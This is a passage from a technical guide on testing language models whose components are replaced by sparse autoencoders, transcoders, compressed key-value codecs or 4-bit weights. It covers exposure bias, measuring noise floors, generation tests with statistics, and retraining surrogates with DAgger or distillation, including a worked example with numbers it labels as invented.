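A spread of 56 points is too large to come from sampling noise. O'Neill and Reid report testing these codecs on 100 problems, which gives a standard error of about 5 points. (At least some of the samples must have been a different size, because a score of 52.2% is impossible with 100 problems.) However, the codec across heads did best at the highest compression. Lost information can't explain that, but a training run that happened to end badly might.

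O'Neill and Reid ran a separate series of codecs with different generation software. When compression fell from 2.67× to 2×, KL barely changed, from 0.0157 to 0.0155 nats, but GSM8K accuracy rose from 57.5% to 75.0%. They think the larger code preserved the few tokens that decide an answer. Such a change would barely affect an average over all tokens.

These results don't contradict the theory. At 0.059 nats per token, the KL divergence totals 15 nats over 256 tokens, and the theory's limits on success rates become uninformative well below that total. The results also don't prove that errors compounded. The KL values come from general held-out text, so a codec could be worse on arithmetic whether the altered model or the original wrote the context. Scoring each codec on the original model's GSM8K solutions would test this.

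### Long solutions before and after retraining

Failures were larger on longer answers. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, the model could write up to 2,048 tokens. O'Neill and Reid tested each codec after the usual training on given text and again after on-policy distillation, which trained the codec to match the original model's predictions on text the compressed model had written.

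| Compression | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | No answer before | No answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | | 2% | |
| 3.2× | 46% | 70% | 21% | 6% |
| 4× | 43% | 66% | 15% | 3% |
| 5.33× | 53% | 69% | 12% | 3% |
| 10.67× | 65% | 69% | 9% | 7% |
| 21.33× | 66% | 62% | 11% | 5% |

At 4× compression, retraining raised accuracy from 43% to 66%. Fewer solutions ran on without reaching an answer, which explains part of the gain, but their share fell by only 12 points. At least 11 of the 23 points therefore came from problems the model had previously answered incorrectly.

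O'Neill and Reid attribute the failures to exposure bias. Their best evidence is the retraining, which kept the original model's predictions as the target but changed the source of the contexts. They also sorted 300 solutions at 3.2× compression by length. Before retraining, the altered model's accuracy fell much faster with length than the original model's did, and the share of solutions without an answer jumped in the longest group. This evidence is weaker because length is partly a result of failure. A solution that never ends will be in the longest group regardless of what went wrong or where.

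If the new training text was longer or more mathematical than the old, the gain from retraining may have come from that text's similarity to the test rather than from exposing the codec to its own mistakes. The earlier training used sequences of 512 tokens, while a MATH-500 prompt contained four worked examples and the solution could run to another 2,048 tokens. A control codec, trained for equally long on solutions by the original model, would distinguish the two explanations.

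Before retraining, the codec with the smallest code beat the one at 4× by 23 points, so a lack of space doesn't explain the poor result at 4×. A larger codec may have fitted its training text too closely, which would make it more fragile on unfamiliar text. Results at the same compression also vary within the paper. Its broader set of benchmarks lists MATH-500 accuracies of 72% at 3.2× and 52% at 4×, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. However, O'Neill and Reid repeated some evaluations on larger samples, which confirmed the improvement at low compression.

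At 21.33×, retraining reduced the share of unanswered problems but did not raise accuracy, and O'Neill and Reid conclude that the code had already lost information the task needs. A retrieval test supports this conclusion. They hid a five-digit number in filler text of 2,000 to 64,000 tokens and asked the model to repeat it. The original model always succeeded, while the model with the smallest code succeeded in at most 20% of trials at any length. Little drift can build up over five digits, so this codec must have lost the number itself. The same model's MMLU score was only 1.4 points below the original's.

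### Weights cut to four bits

*Precision on Demand* (Khan, L and Misri, 2026) reports the fixed-text score, the point of departure and the accuracy for the same pair of models. Qwen3-0.6B with its weights stored at 8 bits each serves as the original model here, and the altered version uses only the top four bits of each weight. Both attempted 150 GSM8K problems with greedy decoding, generating at most 384 tokens for each.

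The fixed text was suitable because it consisted of the 8-bit model's own solutions. Over its 36,724 positions, the mean KL was 0.0203 nats and the top token changed 3.79% of the time. When each model generated its own solutions, the 8-bit model solved 64.0% of the problems and the 4-bit model solved 55.3%. The 4-bit model failed on 26 problems that the 8-bit model had solved, and solved 13 that the 8-bit model had failed. The difference of 8.7 points is of borderline statistical significance (*p* = 0.053, 95% interval from 0.7 to 16.7 points).

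The 4-bit model showed no sign of runaway generation. Its solutions averaged 258 tokens, compared with 245 for the original model, and about 11% of each model's solutions reached the length limit. Khan and colleagues did not measure KL divergence on text the 4-bit model generated, so we can't tell from their study whether its errors grew with length.

### Why the texts separate at the third token

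At a constant flip rate of 3.79%, half of all pairs would have separated after about 18 tokens. The observed median separation was at index 2, which is the third token because the index in the paper's examples starts at zero.

Khan and colleagues found that flips were concentrated where the 4-bit model's entropy was high. At the median first departure, entropy was higher than at 87% of all positions. Entropy is also high at the opening of a solution, because there are many ways to begin, such as "We are given" or "Let's break down the problem". A flip rate of about 21% per token is enough to separate half of all pairs within the first three tokens. Those three tokens would account for 0.6 flips, out of an average of about nine in a 245-token solution, so a high rate at the start is compatible with an overall rate of 3.79%.

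The prompts may have contributed too. All 150 asked for the same kind of solution, so many probably led to the same few openings. If the 4-bit model resolves one common near tie differently, it will do so in many solutions. Reading the prompt at 4 bits may also have introduced errors. Khan and colleagues estimate resource use with the prompt read at 8 bits in every configuration except the one that runs entirely at 4 bits. If their fixed-text test also used 8-bit activations for the prompt, it left out errors that the free-running 4-bit model had from the start.

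Early departures like these mostly change wording. For example, after "We are told that a candle", the 8-bit model started bold text, while the 4-bit model wrote "melts". After "break down the problem step by step", one model wrote a colon and the other a full stop. Although half the pairs had diverged by the third token, both versions were right on 70 problems and both wrong on 41, so the outcome was the same for 111 of the 150. The transcoder adapters support the same conclusion, since they disagreed with the original model at hundreds of positions per solution but kept much of its accuracy.

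Different text is sometimes harmful, though. The outcome changed on 39 problems, with gains on some partly offsetting losses on others, for a net loss of 13. Accuracy alone therefore understates how much the model's behaviour changed.

Khan and colleagues also tried to repair the 4-bit model by redoing uncertain steps at 8 bits. One rule redid a step when the two leading tokens were nearly tied, which happened at 15% of steps. On fixed text, this rule covered 94% of flips but only 54% of the total KL. A second rule, based on entropy, redid about the same share of steps and covered 78% of flips and 59% of the KL. In generation, accuracy was 66.0% with the near-tie rule and 62.7% with the entropy rule. Near ties may therefore cause most of the harm in greedy decoding, but 150 problems are too few to tell whether one rule is better, and the study did not test generation with randomly chosen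 steps redone for comparison.

### How closely these errors resemble a surrogate's

The 4-bit model is a milder alteration than a typical surrogate. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) spliced SAE reconstructions into nine language models and found that cross-entropy rose by 0.08 to 0.24 nats per token, which is 4 to 12 times the KL of the 4-bit weights. The comparison is rough, because added cross-entropy and KL are different measures when the original model did not write the text, but it suggests that a spliced model would disagree with its original more often than the 4-bit model did. The trained 4× methods for keys and values, at 0.059 to 0.267 nats, have errors closer to a typical surrogate's.

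The errors also have different origins. Khan and colleagues rounded each weight to the nearest available value, without any training text. Because the rounding was not fitted to particular inputs, their rollouts test the effect of altered tokens entering the context, but not the effect of unfamiliar activations on a trained component. O'Neill and Reid's codec learned from a limited body of text, as surrogates do, and can fail in both ways, so its large improvement after retraining is more relevant to surrogates.

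The codec projects every activation onto the same fixed directions, so it loses the same kind of information at every token. A sparse surrogate selects new features for each token and drops entirely any feature that falls even slightly below the cutoff. This could make the surrogate's errors more abrupt. A small change in the context might remove the one feature that recorded a negation or a carried digit, while rounding would only make it slightly less precise.

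Transcoders may also respond wrongly when their inputs change. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the matrices of derivatives of transcoders and the original MLPs, which describe how outputs react to small changes in the input. In Gemma 3 4B, the two agreed mainly through features that copy a single MLP neuron. These features account for more than half of feature activity in late layers but very little in early ones. A transcoder can therefore nearly match the MLP's output on a familiar activation but react differently once earlier errors have shifted that activation. An MLP with rounded weights keeps the original neurons and should react much more like the original, so the modest loss in the 4-bit model is only weak evidence that transcoders would hold up as well, especially in early layers.

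## How to test a spliced model in generation

In a generation test, the original and spliced models write from the same prompts, and the researcher compares their answers and next-token predictions, then looks for the source of any difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) develops much of this procedure for language models altered to run faster, and most of it carries over to spliced models.

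### Settings and controls

The prompts, length limit and decoding method should match the intended use. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature to make scores less noisy. In one of its examples, with true-or-false questions, going from temperature 1 to 0 triples the variance that remains no matter how many times the model answers each question. Changing the temperature would also change how often a spliced model's small errors lead to different tokens.

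The researcher should record which layers have surrogates, how each surrogate selects its active features, and whether the surrogates run on the prompt, the generated tokens or both. Multiple surrogates have to run in sequential replacement. The researcher should also be careful with stored keys and values, because many servers reuse them when a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one. If the original model has already processed the prompt, the spliced model may reuse the original's keys and values and never run its surrogates on the prompt.

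The test has to run with error terms off, since any surrogate would pass with them on. One trial run beforehand with them on is useful for checking the splicing code, because any difference from the original model beyond rounding means the code has a bug. Kaplan found two defects during development using a similar control, a generation method that provably leaves the output distribution unchanged.

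A second control checks that the test can detect damage. A deliberately weakened surrogate, such as one that keeps only half of its active features, should produce a visible loss.

The researcher also has to decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable. A difference that isn't statistically significant may only mean the test was too small. Kaplan counted an altered model as equivalent to the original only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lay entirely within a margin chosen before the run.

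### How far the original model differs from itself

The original model doesn't always reproduce its own output, so the next step is to compare two of its runs. The difference between them is the noise floor.

When the test uses sampling, the original model answers each prompt twice with different random seeds. When Kaplan did this with Qwen2.5-7B at temperature 0.7, the two answers were both right or both wrong on only 31 of 40 hard mathematics and programming problems. A spliced model could therefore get a different result from the original on nine of these problems without being any worse.

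Greedy decoding can give different texts on repeated runs, although in theory it should give the same text every time. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. The order can depend on the batch size, the number of requests the hardware processes together. The rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, and the texts differ from that token on.

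In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a large Qwen3 model produced 80 different texts in 1,000 greedy completions of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Using greedy decoding, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model gave different texts across these settings for over 90% of MATH-500 problems in the 16-bit number format BF16, but for only 2.2% with 32-bit numbers. On the 30 AIME 2024 competition problems, accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of 9 points across the 12 settings.

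Changing the number format has a similar effect. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared BF16 with FP16, another 16-bit format, and found that the two gave different greedy texts on 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and benchmark. Outside the Qwen family, the texts first differed after a median of 34 to 50 tokens, but with one Qwen2.5 model they differed almost at once on every prompt. The quantization study used a small Qwen3 model, so its median departure at the third token is hard to interpret without that model's own noise floor.

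The simplest way to lower the floor for greedy decoding is to run one request at a time, with 32-bit numbers and no reuse of stored keys and values. In *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), greedy runs at batch size one repeated exactly in all ten configurations when this reuse was off. Software that adds numbers in the same order at every batch size also works, and it made all 1,000 Feynman completions identical. It is slower, but speed matters less in a test than in a product. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that one request that needs such software can cut a server's throughput by 56%.

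The spliced model needs its own noise floor, because altering a model can make it more sensitive to rounding. *Same Request, Different Answer* compared greedy runs of Qwen2.5-7B with and without reuse of stored keys and values. The output differed in 37.4% of multi-step tasks with 16-bit weights and in 82.5% with 4-bit weights. The compressed models had only slightly more near ties, but rounding shifted their top token's lead by more. A sparse surrogate could have a similar effect if a rounding difference moves a feature across its cutoff.

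Per-token KL also has a noise floor. Thinking Machines Lab measured about 0.001 nats between two programs running the same weights, one to generate text and the other to train on it. Scoring all saved text with one program and fixed settings removes most of this difference.

### Why exact token match is a poor pass criterion

If the original model rarely produces the same text under different hardware settings, it would fail an exact-match test against itself. Exact match also penalises harmless differences. Du and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-3B on the HumanEval programming problems in both 16-bit formats. The two versions produced identical tokens for only 26.2% of the problems, but for 97.6% their programs either both passed the tests or both failed.

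Comparing only overall accuracy is too lenient. On 100 GSM8K problems, the same model scored 27% in one format and 28% in the other, yet the outcome changed on 19 of the problems.

A better criterion than the number of changed outcomes is whether significantly more outcomes change from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, found that simply rerunning Llama-3.1 8B changed 1.3% of outcomes. They also tested two versions that used 8-bit numbers in different parts of the computation. The first changed 8.7% of outcomes without losing accuracy, while the second changed 9.0% and lost 0.8 points of accuracy, a highly significant drop.

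### Per-token KL on both models' text

The central measurement compares the two models' predictions on text that each of them wrote:

1. Generate rollouts from the same prompts with both models, and save them as token numbers.
2. Run both models over every rollout and compute the per-token KL, *D*(*c*), at each position.
3. Average the results by position, separately for the original model's text and the spliced model's text.

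This gives two curves, which must start at the same value because the context for the first generated token is only the prompt. If they don't, the two sets of rollouts had different prompts or settings.

If KL grows only on the spliced model's text, the error is probably feeding back through tokens, with the model's own choices leading it into contexts where it predicts worse. If KL grows equally on the spliced model's text and the original model's, the likely cause is context length, because the original model's rollouts contain none of the spliced model's choices. If KL is high on both from the start, the surrogate handles this kind of text badly.

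Kaplan reports a comparison of this kind for Qwen2.5-7B with 3-bit weights, using one minus the total variation distance instead of KL. Averaged over whole responses, the result was the same to three decimal places on the 3-bit model's text and on the original's. But the 3-bit model solved only 12 of 27 mathematics problems, while the original solved 19 in one run and 15 in another. A model can therefore solve fewer problems without drifting, if its errors fall on tokens that matter, such as digits.

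Loops can hide drift because repeated text is easy to predict, and the two models' predictions for it soon match. One looping response in Kaplan's study had a lower perplexity than the normal response to the same prompt. The curves should therefore be computed with and without looping rollouts.

Rollouts also end at different lengths, so an average at token 800 covers only prompts with long answers, which may be harder. Comparing only prompts where both rollouts reach a given length keeps the set of prompts the same along both curves.

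Tokens within one rollout are correlated, so error bars should come from resampling whole prompts rather than single tokens. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) likewise resamples whole groups of related questions, and cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

For greedy decoding, the flip rate at each position is the more relevant measure, and KL at temperature 1 is a useful supplement.

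### Exchanging the prefixes

If the spliced model gives worse answers than the original, the next step is to find out whether the fault lies in the text it has written or in how it continues that text. He et al. compared a model's continuations of human prefixes with continuations of its own prefixes. To adapt this comparison, the researcher cuts both models' rollouts at a fixed position, keeps the prompts where neither model has yet given an answer, and has each model write new continuations of both prefixes.

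- If both models do badly from the spliced model's prefixes, the damage is in the text. It may contain a wrong intermediate result that even the original model doesn't correct.
- If only the spliced model does badly from them, the text is still usable and the surrogate fails on it.
- If the spliced model does badly from either model's prefixes, the surrogate is at fault even without its own mistakes in the context.

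Each model has to process the other's prefix from the saved tokens. If the original model reused the spliced model's stored keys and values, its computation would include the surrogate's errors as well as the text.

### Success by length, repetition and the surrogate's own scores

An evaluation should break down task success by answer length. Failure can make an answer longer, so it is best to sort the prompts by the length of the original model's second sample, which doesn't depend on either of the two scored rollouts.

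An evaluation should count unfinished answers as failures and also report their number separately. A repetition rate is meaningful only in comparison with the original model's rate. Kaplan called a response repetitive if more than 10% of its eight-token sequences were repeats. By this measure, 7% of responses from an unaltered Llama-3.1-8B were repetitive, compared with 23% from the same model with 3-bit weights.

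Comparing the surrogate's reconstruction error on text from the spliced model and text from the original model shows whether generation has produced activations that the surrogate reconstructs poorly. For a transcoder, measuring this error requires running the original MLP too. With several splices, the comparison should start at the earliest spliced layer, because errors there can affect the later ones. An unusual number of active features also suggests unfamiliar input, except in TopK surrogates, where that number is fixed.

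### How many prompts the test needs

Suppose the original model solves 64% of problems and the test should detect a fall to 59%. If the two models answer separate sets of prompts, Miller's sample-size formula becomes

$$n = (z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{\delta^2} = 7.85 \times \frac{0.2304+0.2419}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}480$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates and δ is their difference. The factor 7.85 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The test therefore needs about 1,500 prompts per model.

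Giving both models the same prompts usually requires fewer. Kübler and colleagues show that the noise then depends on the share of outcomes that change, *f*, and the required number is

$$n = (z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\;\frac{f-\delta^2}{\delta^2}$$

| Share of outcomes that change | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 310 |
| 15% | 460 |
| 26% | 810 |
| 47% (outcomes unrelated) | 1,480 |

In the quantization study, 26% of outcomes changed, so its 150 prompts could reliably detect only a fall of about 11 points.

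When prompts are scarce, sampling several answers to each one also reduces noise. In an example by Miller with 198 questions, going from one answer to ten per question lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. For the same number of rollouts, though, new prompts reduce noise more than repeated answers.

### A worked example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. A researcher splices transcoders into four layers of a model that will solve mathematics problems at temperature 0.7, in at most 1,500 tokens. The largest acceptable loss is 3 percentage points. With error terms on, the KL from the original model is 0.0004 nats, so the splicing code works. With error terms off, the two models' answers to 800 prompts are:

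| | Spliced model right | Spliced model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original model right | 388 | 124 |
| Original model wrong | 84 | 204 |

The original model solves 512 problems (64%) and the spliced model solves 472 (59%). Their outcomes differ on 208 problems (26%). Most of this is sampling noise, because a second run of the original model changes 180 outcomes. But the second run's changes nearly cancel, with 92 problems lost and 88 gained, while the spliced model loses 124 and gains only 84.

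If splicing did no harm, each changed outcome would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. The chance of at least 124 losses in 208 is then about 0.003, the same as for 124 heads in 208 coin tosses. This is the exact one-sided McNemar test, which Kübler and colleagues recommend. The standard error of the 5-point loss is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.26-0.05^2}{800}} \approx 0.018$$

which gives a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 8.0 points. The interval extends past the 3-point margin, so the spliced model fails the test.

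The spliced model loses accuracy mostly on long problems. On the 460 prompts where the original model's second sample took up to 600 tokens, the original solves 72% and the spliced model 71%. On the other 340, they solve 53% and 43%. Unfinished answers rise from 16 to 44, which could account for up to 28 of the 40 problems lost.

The KL curves help to identify the cause. These averages cover the 300 prompts where both rollouts reach 600 tokens:

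| Mean KL (nats) | Tokens 1–100 | Tokens 101–300 | Tokens 301–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model's text | 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Spliced model's text | 0.021 | 0.029 | 0.046 |

Per-token KL grows only on the spliced model's text. Over 600 tokens, total KL is 21.7 nats on the spliced model's text and 12.5 on the original model's text, an excess accumulated error of 74%. The lowest transcoder's fraction of variance unexplained is also higher, at 0.27 on the spliced model's text in the last 300 tokens compared with 0.18 on the original's text.

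The researcher then cuts these 300 pairs of rollouts at token 600 and exchanges the prefixes:

| Problems solved | Original model continues | Spliced model continues |
|---|---|---|
| Original model's prefix | 55% | 52% |
| Spliced model's prefix | 53% | 43% |

The original model scores almost as well when it continues the spliced model's text as when it continues its own, so the spliced model's text is still usable. Replacing the original model with the spliced one lowers the score by 3 points when the prefixes come from the original and by 10 when they come from the spliced model. This 7-point difference has a standard error of about 4, so it isn't conclusive by itself. But the KL curves and the reconstruction error also suggest that the transcoders fail on text the spliced model wrote, and that context length is not the main cause.

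### Symptoms, likely causes and next checks

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Output differs from the original's beyond the noise floor with error terms on | Bug in the splicing code | Compare activations layer by layer |
| The two KL curves start at different values | Different prompts or settings, or reused keys and values | Repeat with reuse off |
| KL is high on both models' text from the start | The surrogate handles this kind of text badly | Measure reconstruction error by type of text |
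| KL grows equally on both models' text | Context length | Score long documents position by position |
| KL grows only on the spliced model's text | Feedback through tokens | Exchange prefixes; measure reconstruction error on both texts |
| KL falls late in the rollout while repetition rises | Loops that both models can predict | Recompute KL without looping rollouts; have the original model continue from just before a loop |
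| KL is the same on both models' text, but success falls | Errors on a few decisive tokens | Look at the largest KL values and at flips on digits, negations and answers |
| The original model also fails from the spliced model's prefixes | Mistakes already in the text | Find the first wrong step and the KL there |
| Many answers are unfinished without repetition | The spliced model rarely chooses to stop | Compare the probability of the end-of-text token after complete answers |
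| Texts separate early, but success is unchanged | Near ties between equally good wordings | Compare the first departure with the original model's noise floor |
| Success falls, but the confidence interval includes zero | Too few prompts, or no real loss | Add prompts until the interval is narrower than the margin |

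## How to retrain a surrogate on text it generated

When per-token KL grows only on the spliced model's own text, the surrogate's training data probably contained too little text of that kind, and the natural remedy is to add more. The result depends on which model generates the new text and what the surrogate is trained to reproduce. A poor choice of either can improve generation while making the surrogate a worse description of the original model.

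### DAgger

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is the best-known algorithm for training a learner on states it reaches by itself. In its simplest form, Ross and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Record the expert's states and choices, and train a first learner on them.
2. Let the learner act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Label each of those states with the choice the expert would have made there.
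4. Add the labelled states to all the earlier data, and train a new learner on the whole set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the learner that does best in validation.

The expert can also make some of the choices in step 2, with a probability that shrinks each round. Without this help, a poor early learner may spend most of its time in states that a better one would never reach.

Ross and colleagues first tried DAgger on video games. In a racing game, a controller trained only on a human's laps didn't improve with more of them, because they were nearly identical and never showed how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so a controller trained on its play often got stuck against one.

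A third test, on handwriting, is closer to text generation because the learner read a word one letter at a time and used its previous guess as an input. Accuracy was 82% when the learner read each letter separately, 83.6% when it was trained with the correct previous letter, and 85.5% with DAgger.

DAgger's guarantee comes from comparing the learners of all *N* rounds with the best fixed learner in hindsight. Let *L*_i(π) be the error rate of learner π in the states that learner *i* visited. Then

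$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_i(\pi_i) \;\le\; \varepsilon_N + \gamma_N, \qquad \varepsilon_N = \min_{\pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_i(\pi)$$

where γ_N, the regret, shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on. Each term on the left is a learner's error rate in its own states, so at least one learner has a rate of at most ε_N + γ_N there. If recoverability is *u*, so that one wrong step costs at most *u* when the expert takes over, that learner satisfies

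$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + u\,T\,\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

after a number of rounds roughly proportional to *uT*. For example, with *u* = 2, ε_N = 1% and *T* = 1,000, the term that grows with length is 20, while the quadratic bound for behaviour cloning would allow the maximum loss of 1,000.

DAgger's proof requires a strongly convex loss, which a surrogate with a trained encoder doesn't have, so DAgger is a heuristic for surrogates. The term ε_N is the error of the best single learner on all the data collected so far. A surrogate with few active features may be unable to fit both ordinary text and its own odd text, and its errors would then grow linearly but at a high rate.

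### The same loop for a spliced model

For a spliced model, the expert is the original model:

1. Generate rollouts with the spliced model, with error terms off and the decoding settings of the intended use.
2. Run the original model over the saved tokens, and record the surrogate's targets at every position.
3. Add these to the existing data, including the text from the first training.
4. Refit the surrogate on the whole set.
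5. Repeat, and choose among the versions with a generation test on prompts that no round has used.

No published work seems to have applied this whole loop to a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder. The closest evidence comes from O'Neill and Reid's codec, whose accuracy on long solutions largely recovered after it was trained on text it had generated.

Labels are much easier to get here than in robotics. The spliced model takes 1,000 steps to write 1,000 tokens, but the original model can label the finished text in a single parallel forward pass. The original also gives the same predictions for a text regardless of who wrote it. Human experts are less reliable, and *How to Guide Your Learner* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) notes that people label actions less well when they aren't in control of the system. Because the original accepts any text, a researcher can also use it to label edited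 rollouts, such as one with a wrong digit corrected.

Rollouts that get stuck in loops can make up too much of the training data because they are long. If 5% of rollouts repeat a phrase until they reach a 4,000-token limit and the rest end after 400 tokens, the looping rollouts supply about a third of all tokens but cover very few distinct contexts. Cutting each loop after a few repetitions avoids this imbalance.

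Letting the original choose some tokens can also keep rollouts useful. In the method of Liu, Xu and colleagues, the expert takes over only where the loss from the learner's action would exceed a set threshold. There is no ready measure of that loss for a spliced model, but the original could choose the token wherever per-token KL is high. As in DAgger, the original has to choose fewer tokens over the rounds until it chooses none, or the training text will again lack the consequences of the surrogate's mistakes.

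### What the surrogate should learn to output

Let *x* be the activation that the original model computes at some position of a rollout, and let *x̃* be what the surrogate receives there in the spliced model. With a single splice, the two are equal, so retraining on reconstruction is ordinary training on different text. With several splices, *x̃* contains errors from the lower surrogates, and the researcher has to choose a target.

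| Target | What the surrogate learns | Effect on it as a description of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder: MLP(*x̃*) | The MLP's response to the altered input | Describes the same MLP over a wider range of inputs |
| Transcoder: MLP(*x*) | The MLP's response plus a correction for errors from below | Mixes the MLP's function with repairs |
| SAE: *x̃* | To rebuild whatever arrives | Still describes the activation, but may gain features for the lower surrogates' errors |
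| SAE: *x* | To remove errors from below | Becomes partly a repair tool |
| Output probabilities | Whatever makes the predictions match | Leaves the steps in between unconstrained |

The choice of training target changes what a transcoder learns. Suppose that one MLP outputs 1.0 and a later MLP doubles it to 2.0. The transcoder replacing the first MLP always outputs 20% too little, so it outputs 0.8. Given 0.8, the later MLP would output 1.6. If the later MLP's transcoder is trained on that target, it learns to double its input, as the MLP does. If its target is the clean output of 2.0, it learns to multiply by 2.5.

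The second transcoder restores the right output and probably improves the text, but it misrepresents the original model. Raising the first MLP's output by 1 in the original model raises the second MLP's output by 2, while this transcoder predicts a rise of 2.5.

If a lower SAE has dropped the feature for "not", an upper SAE can restore the clean activation only by estimating that feature from others. These estimates can reduce the average error and still be wrong on the sentences where the negation matters.

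Computing MLP(*x̃*) is fast because it requires only the frozen MLP at that layer. The altered inputs change whenever a lower surrogate changes, so the program has to recompute them after each refit, but it can keep the same text. This target is a sensible first choice because it doesn't train the surrogate to correct other components, but errors from lower layers still pass through as they would through the real MLP.

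### Matching output probabilities on fixed text

Another option is to change the training target and keep the same text. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) froze the language model and trained SAEs to minimise the KL divergence between the original and spliced models' outputs, plus a sparsity penalty. With the same number of active features, these end-to-end SAEs increased GPT-2 small's cross-entropy by less than 45% as much as ordinary SAEs did, but took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train.

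A short fine-tune gets most of this benefit. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on reconstruction and used a combined loss only for the last 25 million tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\Big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The program recomputes α for every batch so that the two loss terms always have equal weight, even though their raw sizes differ by a factor of 50 to 1,000. Fine-tuning cut the added cross-entropy by 20% to 50%, and the combined loss worked better than KL alone. However, with only 20 active features per token, the fine-tuned SAEs did worse than SAEs trained end to end from the start.

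Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, report that KL fine-tuning can also improve transcoders' performance in the spliced model. A third option, used in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), is to keep the SAE fixed and adapt the language model through small additions to its weights. This is a poor choice for studying the original model, because the SAE is then paired with a modified one.

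These experiments all used given text, so the surrogates never trained on contexts containing tokens they had generated. The fine-tuning should still help generation somewhat, because a lower KL per token means fewer wrong tokens and later departures, even if the surrogate handles what follows them no better.

### Scheduled sampling and the wrong next token

Scheduled sampling replaces some tokens in the training context with the model's own predictions, but the target is still the next token in the corpus. For each token in a training text, Bengio and colleagues choose at random whether the context keeps the true token or gets the model's prediction. The probability of keeping the true token falls as training goes on.

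Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, showed that this objective has the wrong optimum. Take texts of two tokens, and let ε be the probability of keeping the true first token. If the model already predicts the first token correctly, its best prediction for the second is

$$Q(w_2 \mid w_1) = \varepsilon\,P(w_2 \mid w_1) + (1-\varepsilon)\,P(w_2)$$

The second term does not depend on *w*₁. Suppose half of all texts are "hot tea" and half are "iced coffee". When the model replaces "iced" with "hot", the training target is still "coffee". Even with unlimited data, the model should therefore learn to follow "hot" with "coffee" a quarter of the time at ε = 0.5 and half the time at ε = 0.

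The captioning results fit Huszár's argument. A model always trained on its own tokens scored 11.2 on BLEU-4, compared with 28.8 for ordinary training. Bengio and colleagues instead attributed the low score to such a model's difficulty in learning the task at all. Huszár suspected that scheduled sampling had succeeded partly because training stopped before reaching the optimum.

DAgger avoids the problem because the expert labels the state that the learner reached. The original model still predicts "tea" when it is run on "hot". The same error could enter a surrogate's training if a program took targets from the original model's rollout and matched them by position to the spliced model's rollout. The targets have to come from running the original model on exactly the same tokens as the spliced model.

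### FaithfulSAE as a control

In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on text that the original model generated. They gave each model an empty prompt and collected up to 180 million tokens. One of their measures is the share of "fake" features, which are active on more than 10% of random token sequences. This share was lower than in SAEs trained on web text for five of seven models.

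They also tested how many features reappeared when training started from a different random seed. For Pythia 2.8B, 29% reappeared with the model's own text and 13% to 22% with instruction data. Web text usually did slightly better than the model's own text. On LLaMA 3.1 8B, for example, 10.7% of features reappeared with the Pile and 9.1% with self-written text. The evidence for training on the model's own text is therefore mixed.

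FaithfulSAE addresses corpus shift rather than exposure bias, so it is a good control for DAgger, like the one suggested for O'Neill and Reid's codec. One copy of the surrogate trains on the original model's rollouts and another trains on the spliced model's, with the same prompts and number of tokens. Only a larger gain for the second copy shows that training on its own mistakes helped. The prompts should come from the intended use, because text generated from an empty prompt may not resemble answers to questions.

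### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes a response, and training moves its next-token distribution at each position towards the teacher's. Here the student is the spliced model, the teacher is the original model, and only the surrogate's weights change. The usual loss is the reverse KL, KL(*Q*‖*P*), where *P* is the original model's next-token distribution and *Q* is the spliced model's. Using the forward KL, KL(*P*‖*Q*), at each position instead gives the generation loss from the comparison with imitation learning.

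To save memory, many programs estimate the reverse KL from the sampled token alone and give it a reward of ln *P* − ln *Q*. If the spliced model wrote a token with probability 0.5 and the original would have written it with probability 0.1, the reward is −1.6, and training makes the token less likely. Using the full distributions takes more memory but gives a less noisy signal. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation*, tried the shortcut of computing the forward KL over only the teacher's most probable tokens, and the student's average on three mathematics benchmarks fell from 41% to 1%.

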